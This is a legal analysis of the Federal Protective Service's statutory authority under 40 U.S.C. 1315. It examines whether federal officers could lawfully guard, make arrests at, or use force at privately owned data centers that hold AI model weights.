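# The Federal Protective Service: its legal authority and whether it can guard privately owned compute facilities

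## The Federal Protective Service and the question of private compute facilities

The Federal Protective Service (FPS), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is the police and security service for the US federal government's civilian buildings. Its officers carry guns, make arrests and investigate crimes against the property and people they protect. Most of the buildings are ordinary workplaces that the General Services Administration (GSA) owns or leases for other agencies. In his testimony to a Senate committee, *Examining the Security of Federal Facilities*, FPS director Cline (2023) counted more than 8,500 non-military facilities and about 1.4 million people who work in or visit them each day.

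Much of the daily work of FPS is closer to building security than to crime-fighting. Inspectors look for weak points in buildings and recommend protective measures to the agencies inside. Other staff monitor alarms from central stations, and officers answer calls and follow up on threats. Most of the guards at the doors work for private contractors and do not have federal police powers. According to Cline, FPS made 4,102 recommendations to add or upgrade protective measures in fiscal year 2023, compared with 1,246 arrests and citations.

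Federal Protective Service officers get their police powers from a single section of federal law, 40 U.S.C. 1315, *Law enforcement authority of Secretary of Homeland Security*. The section's scope determines whether those powers could extend to a private compute facility, meaning a company-owned data center that holds the weights of the company's advanced AI models. Congress wrote the section to cover the government's own premises, and although it has widened the authority since 1948, every version has kept a link to the federal government.

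### How the authority arose

FPS traces its origins to 1790, when six night watchmen began guarding government buildings in what became Washington. Its legal history starts on June 1, 1948, when Congress allowed the head of the Federal Works Agency to appoint uniformed guards as special police. Their job was to police public buildings and other areas under that agency's jurisdiction, according to *The Federal Protective Service and Contract Security Guards* (Reese 2008), a history for the Congressional Research Service.

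The special police had the powers of sheriffs and constables, but only on that government property. They could enforce laws for the protection of people and property, prevent breaches of the peace, and break up fights and unlawful assemblies. Under the wording in force until 2002, they could not deliver court papers in civil suits. Guards who took on the role got no extra pay.

The Federal Works Agency published the first rules of conduct for federal buildings in May 1949. On June 30, Congress abolished the agency and gave its functions, including building protection, to GSA.

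The 1948 act dealt with uniformed guards. In September 1961 Congress also allowed the GSA Administrator to empower employees who did investigative work to act as nonuniformed special police. These employees could carry firearms on federal property and while traveling, but they could arrest without a warrant only for offenses on the property, and only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the offense was a federal felony and that the person was guilty of it.

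The GSA Administrator created the Federal Protective Service by an internal order in January 1971, which brought uniformed and nonuniformed officers together. Neither act had established an organization by that name. Congress had authorized the Administrator to appoint special police, and section 1315 now likewise authorizes the Secretary of Homeland Security to designate officers. FPS officers therefore get their police powers from the Secretary or someone acting for the Secretary.

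The present text dates from 2002. That August, Congress moved the 1948 and 1961 provisions into section 1315 with light rewording, as part of a reorganization of title 40. It then replaced them in the Homeland Security Act of November 25, 2002. The old provisions covered property that the federal government owned or occupied and that was also under the GSA Administrator's charge and control. The new text dropped the second condition, and the Secretary must now protect property "owned, occupied, or secured by the Federal Government". Congress also let officers work outside the property when needed to protect it, which the old law generally had not allowed.

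FPS moved from GSA to the new Department of Homeland Security on March 1, 2003, and the department placed it inside Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the immigration agency. In 2009 the Secretary moved it to the National Protection and Programs Directorate. In 2018 Congress renamed that directorate the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and authorized the Secretary to move FPS elsewhere in the department. Since October 1, 2019, FPS has been part of the Management Directorate, which belongs to the department's headquarters. These later moves changed whom the director of FPS reports to but did not change the wording of section 1315, which Congress wrote in 2002.

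### Three kinds of federal jurisdiction over land

Section 1315 deals with who may police federal property. A separate legal concept, legislative jurisdiction, determines which criminal law applies on a given piece of land. The Department of Homeland Security's *Protection of Federal Property* (2025), the proposal that led to the department's rules of conduct on federal property, distinguishes three kinds of legislative jurisdiction.

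- **Exclusive jurisdiction.** The federal government alone has law enforcement authority over the land, and only federal criminal law applies there.
- **Concurrent jurisdiction.** The federal government and the state both have authority, and each may prosecute people who break its own laws.
- **Proprietary jurisdiction.** The state has primary jurisdiction and keeps its ordinary criminal law. The federal government has the rights of an owner or tenant, and federal laws that apply everywhere remain in force, as do the agency's own regulations.

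The distinction makes little difference to FPS for many crimes. Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which contains most federal criminal law, includes offenses that apply nationwide and others specific to federal facilities, such as bringing weapons or explosives into them. FPS officers enforce both under all three kinds of jurisdiction.

The difference matters for crimes that are federal only because of where they happen. Some offenses in Title 18 apply only within the "special maritime and territorial jurisdiction of the United States", which on land roughly means places where the federal government has taken on a state's lawmaking role. Prosecutors can charge these offenses on land under exclusive or concurrent jurisdiction, but not on proprietary land.

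A second law with the same limit is the Assimilative Crimes Act, 18 U.S.C. 13, under which the federal government borrows state criminal law to fill gaps in its own. It applies only if the land is under exclusive or concurrent federal jurisdiction, no federal law already covers the conduct, and the surrounding state has a law that does. If someone does something that only state law forbids in a federal building under exclusive jurisdiction, an FPS officer can use the state offense as the basis for a federal charge. The officer cannot do this in a federal office where jurisdiction is proprietary. The case there belongs to the state unless FPS has an agreement with state or local authorities that lets its officers enforce their law.

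The second building is much more typical. According to the Department of Homeland Security, fewer than 10 percent of GSA facilities are under known exclusive or concurrent jurisdiction. (The word "known" suggests that the government may not have determined the jurisdiction of every building.) FPS mostly polices places where state criminal law still applies and where local police and prosecutors also have a role.

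A privately owned data center with no federal tenant falls under none of the three kinds, since the federal government neither owns nor occupies it. State criminal law applies there, along with the federal criminal laws that apply nationwide.

### Why AI developers might want police protection

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and they are stored as files. A developer may need months of computing on a very large number of chips to produce them. Anyone who copies the files has the model without paying to train it, and because the original stays in place, the owner may not learn of the theft for some time. A thief would probably prefer to copy the files over a network, but a person who gets inside the building where the machines are kept can steal, tamper with or destroy equipment.

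Such a building contains targets other than weights. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's advice to developers, describes American data centers as attractive to foreign adversaries because they concentrate sensitive data, house export-controlled advanced chips and depend on control systems that an attacker could manipulate. The firm also cites the drone strikes on two Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. Those strikes were part of an armed conflict, and guards or police would not have been the right defense against them.

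The American cases so far involve individuals. The closest to a break-in at a data center occurred in Mesa, Arizona, on June 21, 2026. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation*, the county attorney alleges that a 23-year-old man entered a fenced-off electrical substation that powers a nearby data center and caused an explosion while trying to put a homemade bomb on a breaker. He suffered severe burns and called 911 himself, according to KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026). The explosion caused about $150,000 in damage. A grand jury has indicted him on charges that include arson, burglary and weapons misconduct, and his trial is set for March 2027. The substation belonged to the power utility, not the data center's owner, so the case is only partly comparable to a break-in at a data center. Still, it shows that such a case goes first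 to local authorities, here the Mesa police and the county attorney.

Federal authorities took a larger part in a case in San Francisco two months earlier. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* reports prosecutors' allegations that a 20-year-old man threw a firebomb at the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home, then went to the company's headquarters, smashed glass doors with a chair, and told security staff that he meant to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. He faces state charges of attempted murder and arson, and federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm. He has pleaded not guilty. Neither the house nor the headquarters was federal property, but the FBI and federal prosecutors could still act because some federal crimes do not depend on who owns the land where they happen. The FBI investigated and filed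 a complaint, while the company's own security staff guarded the building.

These cases are too few to show a wave of attacks. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, examined the San Francisco attack together with an April shooting at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data center. Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) reports that the center's researchers saw the potential for a new source of terrorism but found no coordinated campaign, and that neither attack killed anyone. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, likewise judged that credible threats make up a small fraction of online opposition to data centers, and found that direct threats tend to focus on sabotaging infrastructure, with fewer aimed at people. None of the three American cases involves an alleged attempt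 to take model weights. The concern about armed theft rests on what the weights may be worth in the future, while the record so far supports a more ordinary concern about arson and sabotage.

A company that shares the concern can hire guards, as large data centers do, but it cannot give them police powers. Private guards in the United States generally have only the powers that state law gives them, and these vary from state to state. State law matters even for the contract guards at federal buildings, since Reese lists a state weapons permit among the qualifications that FPS required of them in 2008. FPS officers already guard buildings and keep their federal arrest powers across state lines, so a developer might wonder whether the government could post some of them at the developer's gate.

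City and county police with full powers of arrest already cover every data center in the country. *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, a Police1 opinion column by a writer with decades in policing and national security, argues that the problem is preparation. The officer who answers the call will probably come from a few miles away, and may learn only at the gate what the building is and why it matters. If that is right, joint planning and exercises would help more than a new federal power would. The argument for federal officers is stronger where the local department is small or far away and the attacker is capable, although federal officers would also have to be nearby to help.

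### An intruder at the fence

A hypothetical example can test each legal route. A company owns a fenced campus, including the land, the buildings and the servers that store the weights of an advanced model. No federal agency rents space or has staff there. The guards work for the company or for a security firm it hired. One night a man with a gun climbs the fence and walks toward the server building.

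A guard sees the man on a camera. May the guard block his way and hold him until the police arrive? Would that be an arrest, and what legal protection does the guard have if he is wrong about who the man is? If the man keeps walking and does not raise the gun, may anyone shoot him, and does the value of the files inside affect that decision? The answers also depend on what the man has done so far. Climbing the fence may be a trespass under state law, but a federal officer would ordinarily need a federal offense to arrest him.

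If an FPS officer were watching the same man from a car across the road, her authority to act as a federal officer, and not merely as a bystander, would depend first on the kind of property behind the fence. Her power to arrest him would be beyond dispute if he were climbing the fence of a federal courthouse.

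## Which property the law covers

Section 1315 covers a federal courthouse because the federal government owns or occupies the building. The government does neither with a company's data center, so the section could cover one only through a third word, "secured", which Congress added in 2002, used once and did not define. The word could be read to include a private building that the government decides to guard, but that reading fits badly with the rest of the section and would probably fail in court.

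In subsection (a), the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to protect buildings, grounds and other property that the Federal Government owns, occupies or secures, and the people on that property. The Federal Government here includes its agencies and instrumentalities, and its wholly owned and mixed-ownership corporations.

### Ownership and occupation

Ownership is the easiest link to establish, and it need not involve land, because Congress listed "property" separately from buildings and grounds. The department's rules, in Part 139, treat vehicles, equipment and "any movable article" as property the government can own. If an agency installed its own server in a commercial data center, the server would be federal property but the building would still be private. A federal customer that only pays to use a company's model has a weaker claim, because the company would ordinarily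 still own the weights.

Because the section covers "occupied" property, it applies to some privately owned buildings, including the offices that GSA rents for other agencies. It is harder to say how much use counts as occupation when an agency rents only a small part of a building, but in the intruder example no agency rents any space.

The government probably could not bring an AI developer's property under section 1315 just by buying shares in the company, although the section mentions mixed-ownership corporations. In federal law, a mixed-ownership government corporation is normally one that Congress has named on a list in the Government Corporation Control Act, and buying shares does not add a company to that list. Section 1315 does not expressly refer to the list, so a lawyer could argue for a looser, everyday meaning. Even then, a minority holding would be a weak basis for treating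 a company's campus as the government's.

### What Congress changed in 2002

The law used to cover only property in the GSA Administrator's charge and control, which excluded government buildings run by other departments. GSA could send special police to one of those buildings only if the head of the department applied for them.

After Congress dropped that condition, the words "charge or control" remained only in subsection (d), where they identify the agency heads who may ask the Secretary to lend them officers.

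In its 2025 proposal, the Department of Homeland Security described the change as a deliberate expansion by Congress, from the limited protection of property under GSA's authority to the wider duty now in subsection (a). The department cited the sites that FPS protects for it and for the Department of Health and Human Services as examples of non-GSA property. GAO, the audit office of Congress, also listed an expanding mission among the challenges that FPS faced after its move in 2003.

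GSA takes the same view of its own former rules. FPS had enforced GSA's rules of conduct for two decades, and GSA repealed them in January 2026, once Part 139 was in force. GSA explained in the repeal notice, the Federal Register's *FMR Case 2025-16; Federal Management Regulation; Conduct on Federal Property* (2026), that its rules had applied only to property under its own jurisdiction, custody or control, which was less property than FPS protects.

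All of these accounts describe an expansion from one federal landlord to other federal agencies, and none mentions a private building with no federal presence. They are consistent with a narrow reading of "secured", in which it covers federal sites that the older words don't fit well.

### The limit in the opening words

The Secretary's duty under subsection (a) applies only "to the extent provided for by transfers" under the Homeland Security Act. That Act built the new department largely out of existing agencies, and each transfer included certain functions. According to FindLaw's *Functions transferred*, the Act moved the Federal Protective Service out of GSA, "including the functions of the Administrator of General Services relating thereto". A companion provision in the U.S. Code lets GSA keep its powers over the buildings under its jurisdiction, custody or control, except for the law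 enforcement and related security functions that moved.

Read strictly, this limit would bar the Federal Protective Service from guarding a private company's building. The Secretary received the functions GSA had, which were to police federal property in its charge and to lend guards to other agencies on request. The old section did not give GSA the function of guarding a private company's building, so that function could not be transferred, and the word "secured" could not add it.

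The strict reading has a serious weakness. Congress rewrote section 1315 in the same Act that made the transfers. If the opening words limit the Secretary to GSA's old functions, Congress removed the charge-and-control condition and restored it in the same sentence. The department does not read the section that way.

More plausibly, the opening words divide work among federal agencies. Without them, the Secretary would have to protect every building the federal government owns. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Building and Facility Security* (2021), the executive branch has about 113,000 non-military buildings, and around 30 federal law enforcement agencies help protect federal facilities. NASA has its own protective service, for example, and the National Institutes of Health has its own police. FPS protects some 8,500 facilities, or roughly one for every thirteen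 of those buildings, although the two counts come from different years and may not use the same unit.

The department's proposal is consistent with this division of labor. The department said the new rules would not bind federal agencies that get their security elsewhere, such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, which has a separate statute for policing its property. In 2002, Congress also allowed the Secretary to delegate the protection of specific buildings to another federal agency, which makes sense if the Secretary's duty starts out broad and other agencies then take over parts of it.

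On this account, the opening words do not settle what "secured" means, but they still matter for a private data center because a supporter of federal guards would have to identify a transfer that included the function of guarding such places. The nearest candidate is probably the Transportation Security Administration, which moved into the department under the same provision as FPS. Its officers screen passengers in terminals that mostly belong to cities and airport authorities, so a checkpoint is a fair example of a place the government secures without owning. But the agency does that work under aviation law, which provides no basis for guarding a data center.

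### Two readings of "secured"

On the broad reading, the federal government secures a building whenever it chooses to guard it. On the narrow reading, the word covers property that is already under federal protection on some other legal footing. That might include a warehouse that federal agents have seized, an office that an agency has leased but not yet moved into, or a hall that the Secret Service has closed off for an event. (These are illustrations. The section itself contains none.)

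Ordinary English supports the broad reading. People say that guards secure a building without meaning that the guards' employer owns it or works there. Congress also joined the three links with "or", so each should be enough by itself. The purpose of the 2002 Act gives the reading some support too, because the department describes the Act as a response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, meant to better protect the country's assets and critical infrastructure. A member of Congress voting in November 2002 might well have wanted a flexible word.

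Treating a building as "secured" because federal officers guard it is circular, since posting the officers would create the authority to post them. Suppose the Secretary sends officers to a company's campus and defends the decision on the ground that the federal government now secures it. The campus was not secured before the officers arrived, so the Secretary had no duty or power under subsection (a) to send them. The defense works only if some other law already allowed the government to guard the campus, which is what the narrow reading requires.

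The broad reading also fits oddly with the verb. Congress wrote that the Secretary "shall protect" the listed property, which imposes an obligation, yet on the broad reading the Secretary could create that obligation by posting a guard and end it by withdrawing the guard. Ownership and occupation are facts about a building that exist before anyone decides how to protect it, and courts often interpret an ambiguous word in a list consistently with the words around it.

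Courts also try to avoid readings that make a word redundant. "Secured" must therefore cover something that "owned or occupied" does not, though the principle doesn't show how much. Opponents of the broad reading can argue that if "secured" covered everything the government guards, the other two words would be redundant. That argument is weaker than it looks, because "owned" would still be needed to cover federal buildings with no guards.

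### The missing word

The strongest textual evidence is in the rest of the section. Congress gave the Secretary a duty in subsection (a) and the means of carrying it out in the subsections that follow. Those later subsections omit the word "secured" each time they identify the property concerned.

| Part of section 1315 | Subject | Property named |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The Secretary's duty to protect | Owned, occupied, or secured |
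| (b)(1) | Designating officers | Owned or occupied |
| (b)(2)(E) | Investigating offenses against property or the people on it | Owned or occupied |
| (c) | Making rules of conduct | Owned or occupied |
| (d) | Lending officers to another federal agency | Owned or occupied, and in that agency's charge or control |
| (e) | Agreements to enforce state and local law | Owned or occupied |

When Congress uses a word in one part of a law and omits it in another, courts generally presume that it intended the difference. Under that presumption, even if a private data center counted as "secured", the Secretary would have a duty to protect it but no express power to designate officers for it, make rules for it or investigate crimes against it. Subsection (e) also would not authorize an agreement with the state to let FPS officers enforce state law there.

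The simpler of two possible explanations for this difference in wording is untidy drafting. The people who rewrote the section may have carried "owned or occupied" over from the old law into most of the subsections and used a longer phrase only in the general statement at the top. If so, "secured" was probably never meant to reach a large new class of private property, since drafters who intended that would have had more reason to repeat the word in the subsections. The other possibility is that Congress wanted a lighter kind of protection for secured property, such as alarms, inspections and contract guards, but nothing in the section describes one.

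The best reply in defense of the broad reading is that the main police powers do not depend on the property. Under subsection (b)(2), an officer may carry a firearm and make certain arrests "while engaged in the performance of official duties". The Secretary has already designated FPS officers for federal buildings. If guarding a secured campus is one of the Secretary's duties under subsection (a), an officer ordered there is arguably performing an official duty and can use those powers there.

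This is a respectable argument, and a government lawyer would surely make it, but subsection (b)(1) poses a difficulty. Under that subsection, the Secretary designates officers for work connected with protecting property that the government owns or occupies. An assignment to a building that the government neither owns nor occupies is hard to describe as work of that kind. The Secretary can also prescribe "other activities for the promotion of homeland security", but that is a separate power, and using it would not make the campus secured property.

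### The heading and the role of the states

The heading of section 1315 ends with the words "for protection of public property", which weakly supports the narrow reading. Courts may consult a heading when the text is unclear, but they will not let it override clear text. This heading deserves somewhat more weight than one supplied by an editor, because Congress replaced it together with the text in 2002. However, the section plainly covers a rented federal office on private land, so "public property" cannot mean only property the government owns. It presumably means property the government possesses or uses, which would not include a company's server building.

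Ordinary policing in the United States is the responsibility of the states, and the Supreme Court expects Congress to be clear when it means to change that. In Bond v. United States (2014), federal prosecutors had charged a woman under a chemical weapons law for spreading irritant chemicals on a rival's car door and mailbox. The Court held that the law did not cover such a local crime because Congress had not clearly indicated that it should.

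The broad reading of "secured" would let the Secretary station armed federal police at any private building in the country without the state's consent. It would be surprising if Congress had granted that power with one undefined word in a section about public buildings.

The strength of this objection depends on what the officers do. FBI agents already investigate federal crimes on private land in every state, and nobody thinks this displaces the local police. An FPS officer who enforced only nationwide federal crimes at a data center would leave state law as it was. The company would also have agreed to her presence, which removes much of the worry about federal power over private owners. The objection is stronger against federal rules of conduct. If a campus became federal property under Part 139, the rules on trespass, photography, signs and dogs would apply to private land as federal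 law, and breaking them could lead to up to 30 days in jail.

Together, these considerations favor the narrow reading. The circularity and the missing word are the strongest arguments for it. The heading and the states' role in policing add some support, but would be unlikely to persuade a court that was not already leaning that way.

How a court would rule is uncertain. A limited search for decisions that interpret "secured" in section 1315 found none. The search did not include a full review of Justice Department opinions, internal department memoranda or the committee papers behind the 2002 Act, any of which might contain an answer. A lack of reported cases would not be surprising, because FPS mostly guards buildings that the government owns or rents, and defendants therefore seldom have a reason to dispute what "secured" covers.

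### What Part 139 adds

The department had a chance to define the word when it wrote Part 139. *Conduct on Federal Property* (2025), the current text in the government's online edition of its regulations (the eCFR), defines "federal property" as any facility, grounds or other property that the federal government owns, occupies or secures and that is also "under the protection responsibility of the Secretary of Homeland Security".

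Neither condition explains "secured". The rules do define "secure area", but that is a place marked by signs where visitors go through screening, which is a different idea. Nor do they define "protection responsibility". The Secretary's responsibility comes from section 1315, so a reader who follows the definition to its source ends up back at subsection (a). (A separate term, "Federal facility", includes certain buildings that contractors hold solely to carry out a federal mission.)

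In practice, the second condition exempts federal buildings that other agencies protect themselves from the rules. For example, the government may own a veterans' hospital that has its own police, but the hospital is not "Federal property" under Part 139 unless the Secretary is responsible for protecting it.

In explaining the rule, the Department of Homeland Security leaned toward the narrow reading but did not adopt it. Its 2025 proposal called "Federal property" an umbrella term for federal facilities and federal grounds, and described the grounds as land that GSA or another federal agency operates. A company's campus does not fit that description. The department's *Protection of Federal Property; Changed Effective Date* (2025), which moved the starting date earlier, says the rule covers the full scope of the department's authority, and describes that authority as protecting "all federal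 buildings" within its jurisdiction.

The rule's operative provisions are also written for property where a federal agency is present. Either the building's Facility Security Committee, which consists largely of its federal tenants, or the senior official of the only agency there must post the rules. The fee provision allows the Secretary to charge federal agencies, and federal tenants must report crimes to FPS. Section 1315(c) requires the department's regulations to be posted on the property, but at a data center with no federal tenant, nobody would be responsible for posting them.

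In the summary of its June 2025 final rule, the Department of Homeland Security referred to property "owned, operated or secured" by the government, using "operated" instead of "occupied". The operative text has the correct word. The slip suggests that the drafters treated the phrase as a formula and did not weigh each term, so it would be a mistake to read too much into the department's wording. The only submission during the 60-day comment period was outside the rule's scope and gave the drafters no reason to look harder at the phrase.

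### Why a regulation cannot widen the statute

An agency can make only the rules that Congress has empowered it to make. The department issued Part 139 under section 1315(c), which authorizes rules for "property owned or occupied by the Federal Government". It therefore could not amend Part 139 to define "secured" as including any data center that the Secretary agrees to guard, because that definition would cover data centers that the government neither owns nor occupies.

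The existing rule already has this weakness, at least on paper. If "secured" property includes places that the government neither owns nor occupies, Part 139 applies to more property than subsection (c) allows. A court would probably not strike down the whole rule for that reason, because it works as intended at nearly all the buildings where FPS uses it. But a person cited at a site that was merely "secured" would have a good defense. Because breaking the rules is a crime, that person could also rely on the principle that courts resolve serious doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favor.

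Courts are now less likely to defer to the department's reading of the law. For forty years, under a doctrine known as Chevron deference, federal judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still give weight to an agency's view, especially one the agency adopted soon after the law passed and has held consistently. Where Congress has left a choice to the agency, judges respect that choice if it falls within the limits Congress set.

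On those terms, a court would probably give little weight to a new definition of "secured". The department would be issuing it more than two decades after the statute was enacted, and has so far offered no interpretation for a court to respect. The one relevant grant of discretion, in subsection (c), covers only owned or occupied property. A court might carefully consider the department's opinion on practical matters, such as where a federal site's security perimeter should lie, because of its long experience guarding buildings. That experience would matter less in deciding whether Congress had authorized federal police at private companies.

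### The campus with no federal link

The federal government neither owns nor occupies the land where the man is climbing the company's fence, and the company's own guards secure it. On any reading of section 1315, the campus is therefore outside the Secretary's duty to protect that night, and the FPS officer in the car across the road does not bring it within that duty by watching him.

The case is harder if the Secretary, at the company's request, has signed an order assigning her to the gate. A supporter of the broad reading would say that the order made the campus "secured" property and that she is there on official duty. An opponent would answer that no law allowed the order and that she is designated to protect property the government owns or occupies. The text better supports the opponent's reading.

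The dispute would affect what she could arrest him for. Part 139 prohibits entering parts of federal property that are closed to the public, so the climb could be a federal offense at a protected federal building. It also prohibits tampering with a computer or network without authorization, which would matter if he reached the servers. If the company's campus is not federal property, neither rule applies at its fence, and the climb alone gives her no federal ground for an arrest.

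## What federal officers may do, on and off the property

FPS officers can arrest people for federal crimes, including those unrelated to federal buildings. An officer lawfully on duty at a data center could therefore arrest someone for stealing model weights. The officer ordinarily could not arrest that person for trespass, and could not shoot them just to protect the files.

### Who can become a designated officer

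Section 1315 of Title 40 of the U.S. Code lets the Secretary designate "employees of the Department of Homeland Security" as officers and agents. The Secretary cannot designate a company's security staff, local police, or the contract guards at federal buildings, because they do not work for the department.

Most designated officers work for FPS. The Department of Homeland Security says some of its other police officers may also receive the powers, including those in its security office, at its training center and at Mount Weather, an emergency operations site in Virginia.

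The Secretary can delegate the authority to designate officers. Written delegations have passed it to the Under Secretary for Management, who heads the directorate that includes FPS, and from there to the FPS director. An officer designated by someone outside that chain gets no powers under section 1315. This kind of paperwork was the central issue in a 2020 dispute.

### The designations of summer 2020

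After the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020, protests led to long confrontations outside federal buildings, especially in Portland, Oregon. The department sent officers from Customs and Border Protection, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the Transportation Security Administration and the Secret Service to support FPS. These officers had police powers under other laws but usually lacked the powers in section 1315. The FPS director tried to grant them those powers through memoranda in June and July.

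The memoranda did not name any officers. The director worded them as if to individual officers ("I designate you as a law enforcement officer") and referred to an attached distribution list, but the DHS Office of Inspector General's *FPS Did Not Properly Designate DHS Employees Deployed to Protect Federal Properties* (2020) found that no list existed. FPS said that events had moved too fast for it to prepare one and that it had compiled rosters afterward from training attendance. In earlier cases, such as an assignment at border wall construction sites, FPS had time to train and list officers in advance.

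The inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, concluded that the director had designated no one. Section 1315 does not define "designate", so the inspector general used the dictionary meaning, to set someone apart for a duty or office, which a memorandum addressed to no specific person does not do. Adding names later could not fix the problem, because the director's own delegation barred him from letting anyone else make these designations. FPS's training slides also described the powers as belonging only to officers nominated by name on a master list.

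The department's lawyers rejected the finding. FPS argued that the law sets no procedure, that the other agencies had consented, and that the officers had met the Attorney General's guidelines and received training. The lawyers said more than 5,700 officers had taken the course. The inspector general agreed that the law sets no procedure, but he identified several people who went to Portland without any training that FPS could confirm, and some of them used force there. Others arrived before taking the course. In October 2020 FPS began giving new trainees individual letters signed by the director, while the department continued to defend the earlier designations.

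The inspector general has the stronger argument about the memoranda, because they did not show which officers had received the powers. His conclusion is not a court ruling, though, and the officers kept whatever powers their own agencies had given them. A faulty designation also would not necessarily invalidate an arrest. In Virginia v. Moore (2008), the Supreme Court held that an arrest based on probable cause was constitutional even though state law had not authorized it.

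Critics also questioned the delegation itself. Kevin McAleenan had signed the first document in the chain as Acting Secretary in October 2019, and they argued that he did not hold the post lawfully. One federal court found that he did, while two others thought he probably did not. The inspector general took no position.

The episode matters for data centers because a Secretary who wanted to guard several AI campuses at short notice would probably have to borrow officers from elsewhere in the department. Even if the campuses somehow fell within the scope of section 1315, those officers would need valid designations and training before they could act under it.

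### The listed powers

While performing official duties, a designated officer may enforce federal laws and regulations that protect people and property, and may carry a firearm wherever those duties take her. A company could not get a guard with federal police powers by hiring an officer for weekend shifts, because she would not be performing official duties in her spare time.

Congress lets designated officers arrest someone without a warrant in two situations. An officer may arrest a person who commits any federal offense, even a minor one, in her presence. If she did not see the crime, she may make an arrest only for a federal felony, generally a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, and only if she has reasonable grounds to believe the person committed it. Courts treat "reasonable grounds" as roughly the same as probable cause.

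Under 18 U.S.C. 1361, deliberately damaging government property is a felony if the damage exceeds $1,000 and a misdemeanor if it does not. An officer who watches a man break a $300 window in a federal building can arrest him without a warrant. If she arrives ten minutes later and a witness points him out, she needs a warrant to arrest him for the federal misdemeanor. If the window cost $3,000, the offense would be a felony, and the witness's account could be enough for her to arrest him without a warrant.

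Neither ground requires the crime to involve federal property, a large change from the 1961 law. The present wording closely matches the FBI's arrest power in 18 U.S.C. 3052. Most calls do not end in an arrest. According to the department, FPS responded to 17,168 incidents involving people or property in fiscal year 2022 and made 505 arrests.

Designated officers may serve warrants and subpoenas issued under federal authority, including a federal judge's arrest warrant. This power does not cover warrants from state courts.

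The power to investigate is narrower than the power to arrest. An officer may investigate anywhere, but only offenses against property that the government owns or occupies, or against people on that property. FPS can therefore trace a threat against a federal employee to a house in another state. If an officer caught someone stealing from a private company, she might be able to arrest him, but the FBI would probably investigate.

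The last item on the list is other homeland security activities that the Secretary may prescribe. Officers must follow guidelines that the Secretary and the Attorney General have approved when they use any of these powers.

### When an officer may shoot

Section 1315 lets officers carry guns but has no rule on when they may fire them. The Constitution sets a minimum standard. In Tennessee v. Garner (1985), the Supreme Court held that police may not shoot a fleeing suspect unless they have probable cause to believe that he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury.

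The Department of Homeland Security revised its use-of-force policy in February 2023, the most recent revision listed in Just Security's *DHS, DOJ and Customs & Border Patrol Policies*, a collection of federal rules on force. FPS must keep its own policy consistent with the department's, according to GAO's *DHS Should Strengthen Use of Force Data Collection and Analysis* (2023).

Under the policy, an officer may use deadly force only when necessary, meaning that she reasonably believes the person poses an imminent threat of death or serious bodily injury to her or someone else. She may not use it solely to stop him from escaping. She may use it against him as he flees only if she reasonably believes that he poses a significant threat of death or serious physical harm and that deadly force is necessary to prevent the escape.

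If a man drives a truck through a company's gate, an officer may not fire at him unless those same standards justify it. She must first consider the danger that an out-of-control truck would pose to other officers and bystanders. Officers should also avoid unreasonably putting themselves in positions where shooting is the only option, so an officer who can watch an armed intruder from cover has a reason not to step in front of him.

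The policy prohibits deadly force against a person who threatens only himself or property, as Good Morning America reported when the department released it. This is probably the most important rule for a data center, because model weights are property, however much they cost to produce.

The deadly force policy requires an imminent threat, and an officer at a fence has no good way to judge whether someone stealing a dangerous model might use it to kill people months later. Federal rules treat a few objects differently. The Department of Energy, for example, lets its protective officers use deadly force when it reasonably appears necessary to prevent the theft of a nuclear weapon. There is no known equivalent for model weights.

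How far the policy restrains officers depends partly on the evidence after a shooting. NPR's *In the aftermath of deadly shootings, ICE pauses most traffic stops* (2026) reports that ICE agents shot and killed two drivers in less than a week. The department claimed both men had posed a danger, but no video supported its account, and the agents were not wearing body cameras. A former ICE lawyer told NPR that the test is always whether the person posed an imminent threat from the officer's perspective. Data centers usually have many cameras, so a shooting at one would probably leave better evidence.

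The Secretary can change an internal policy without asking Congress. The *DHS Use of Force Oversight Act*, a House bill, would require the Secretary to have a department-wide policy on the use of force.

State prosecutors can charge a federal officer over a shooting, but she has a defense if federal law authorized what she was doing and she did no more than was necessary and proper. In re Neagle (1890), the leading case, freed a deputy marshal who had killed a man while guarding a Supreme Court justice. No statute had expressly assigned the marshal to guard the justice, so a gap in section 1315 might not defeat an FPS officer's defense. But the marshal was protecting a federal judge, and an officer at a company's gate would have a harder time showing that she was doing the federal government's work.

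### Duty outside the property

Officers may work outside federal property only "to the extent necessary to protect the property and persons on the property", and Congress set no distance limit. The department's proposal for Part 139 instead requires the officer's action to be linked to a crime directed at the federal property or the people there. For example, FPS officers can act if a man across the street fires a gun at a federal building.

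To show why the property line matters, the department gives the example of two people who each damage a federal building with a brick, one standing on federal property and the other a foot outside it. Under the old GSA rules, prosecutors could charge the first person either with breaking the rules of conduct or with the crime of damaging government property. They could charge the second only with the damage crime, or with a state crime where one applied. An FPS officer could arrest either person for the federal crime but could cite only the first under the rules.

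Part 139 closed that gap. It bans throwing things at federal property whether or not the thrower is on the property, so officers could now cite both people in the example.

The required link to federal property limits what FPS officers can do at a private data center, even one close to a federal courthouse. Officers protecting the courthouse could act on the company's land against a man at the data center's fence if he carried a bomb large enough to damage the courthouse. But protecting the courthouse would not justify their presence there if he threatened only the company's servers.

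### Agreements to enforce state and local law

The agreements that let FPS officers enforce state and local law can apply beyond a building's walls. One in Washington, for example, extends 300 feet from the buildings it lists. Such agreements matter most where jurisdiction is proprietary. Without one, according to the department, its officers may have to call the local police, wait for an officer to arrive and ask that officer to bring the charge.

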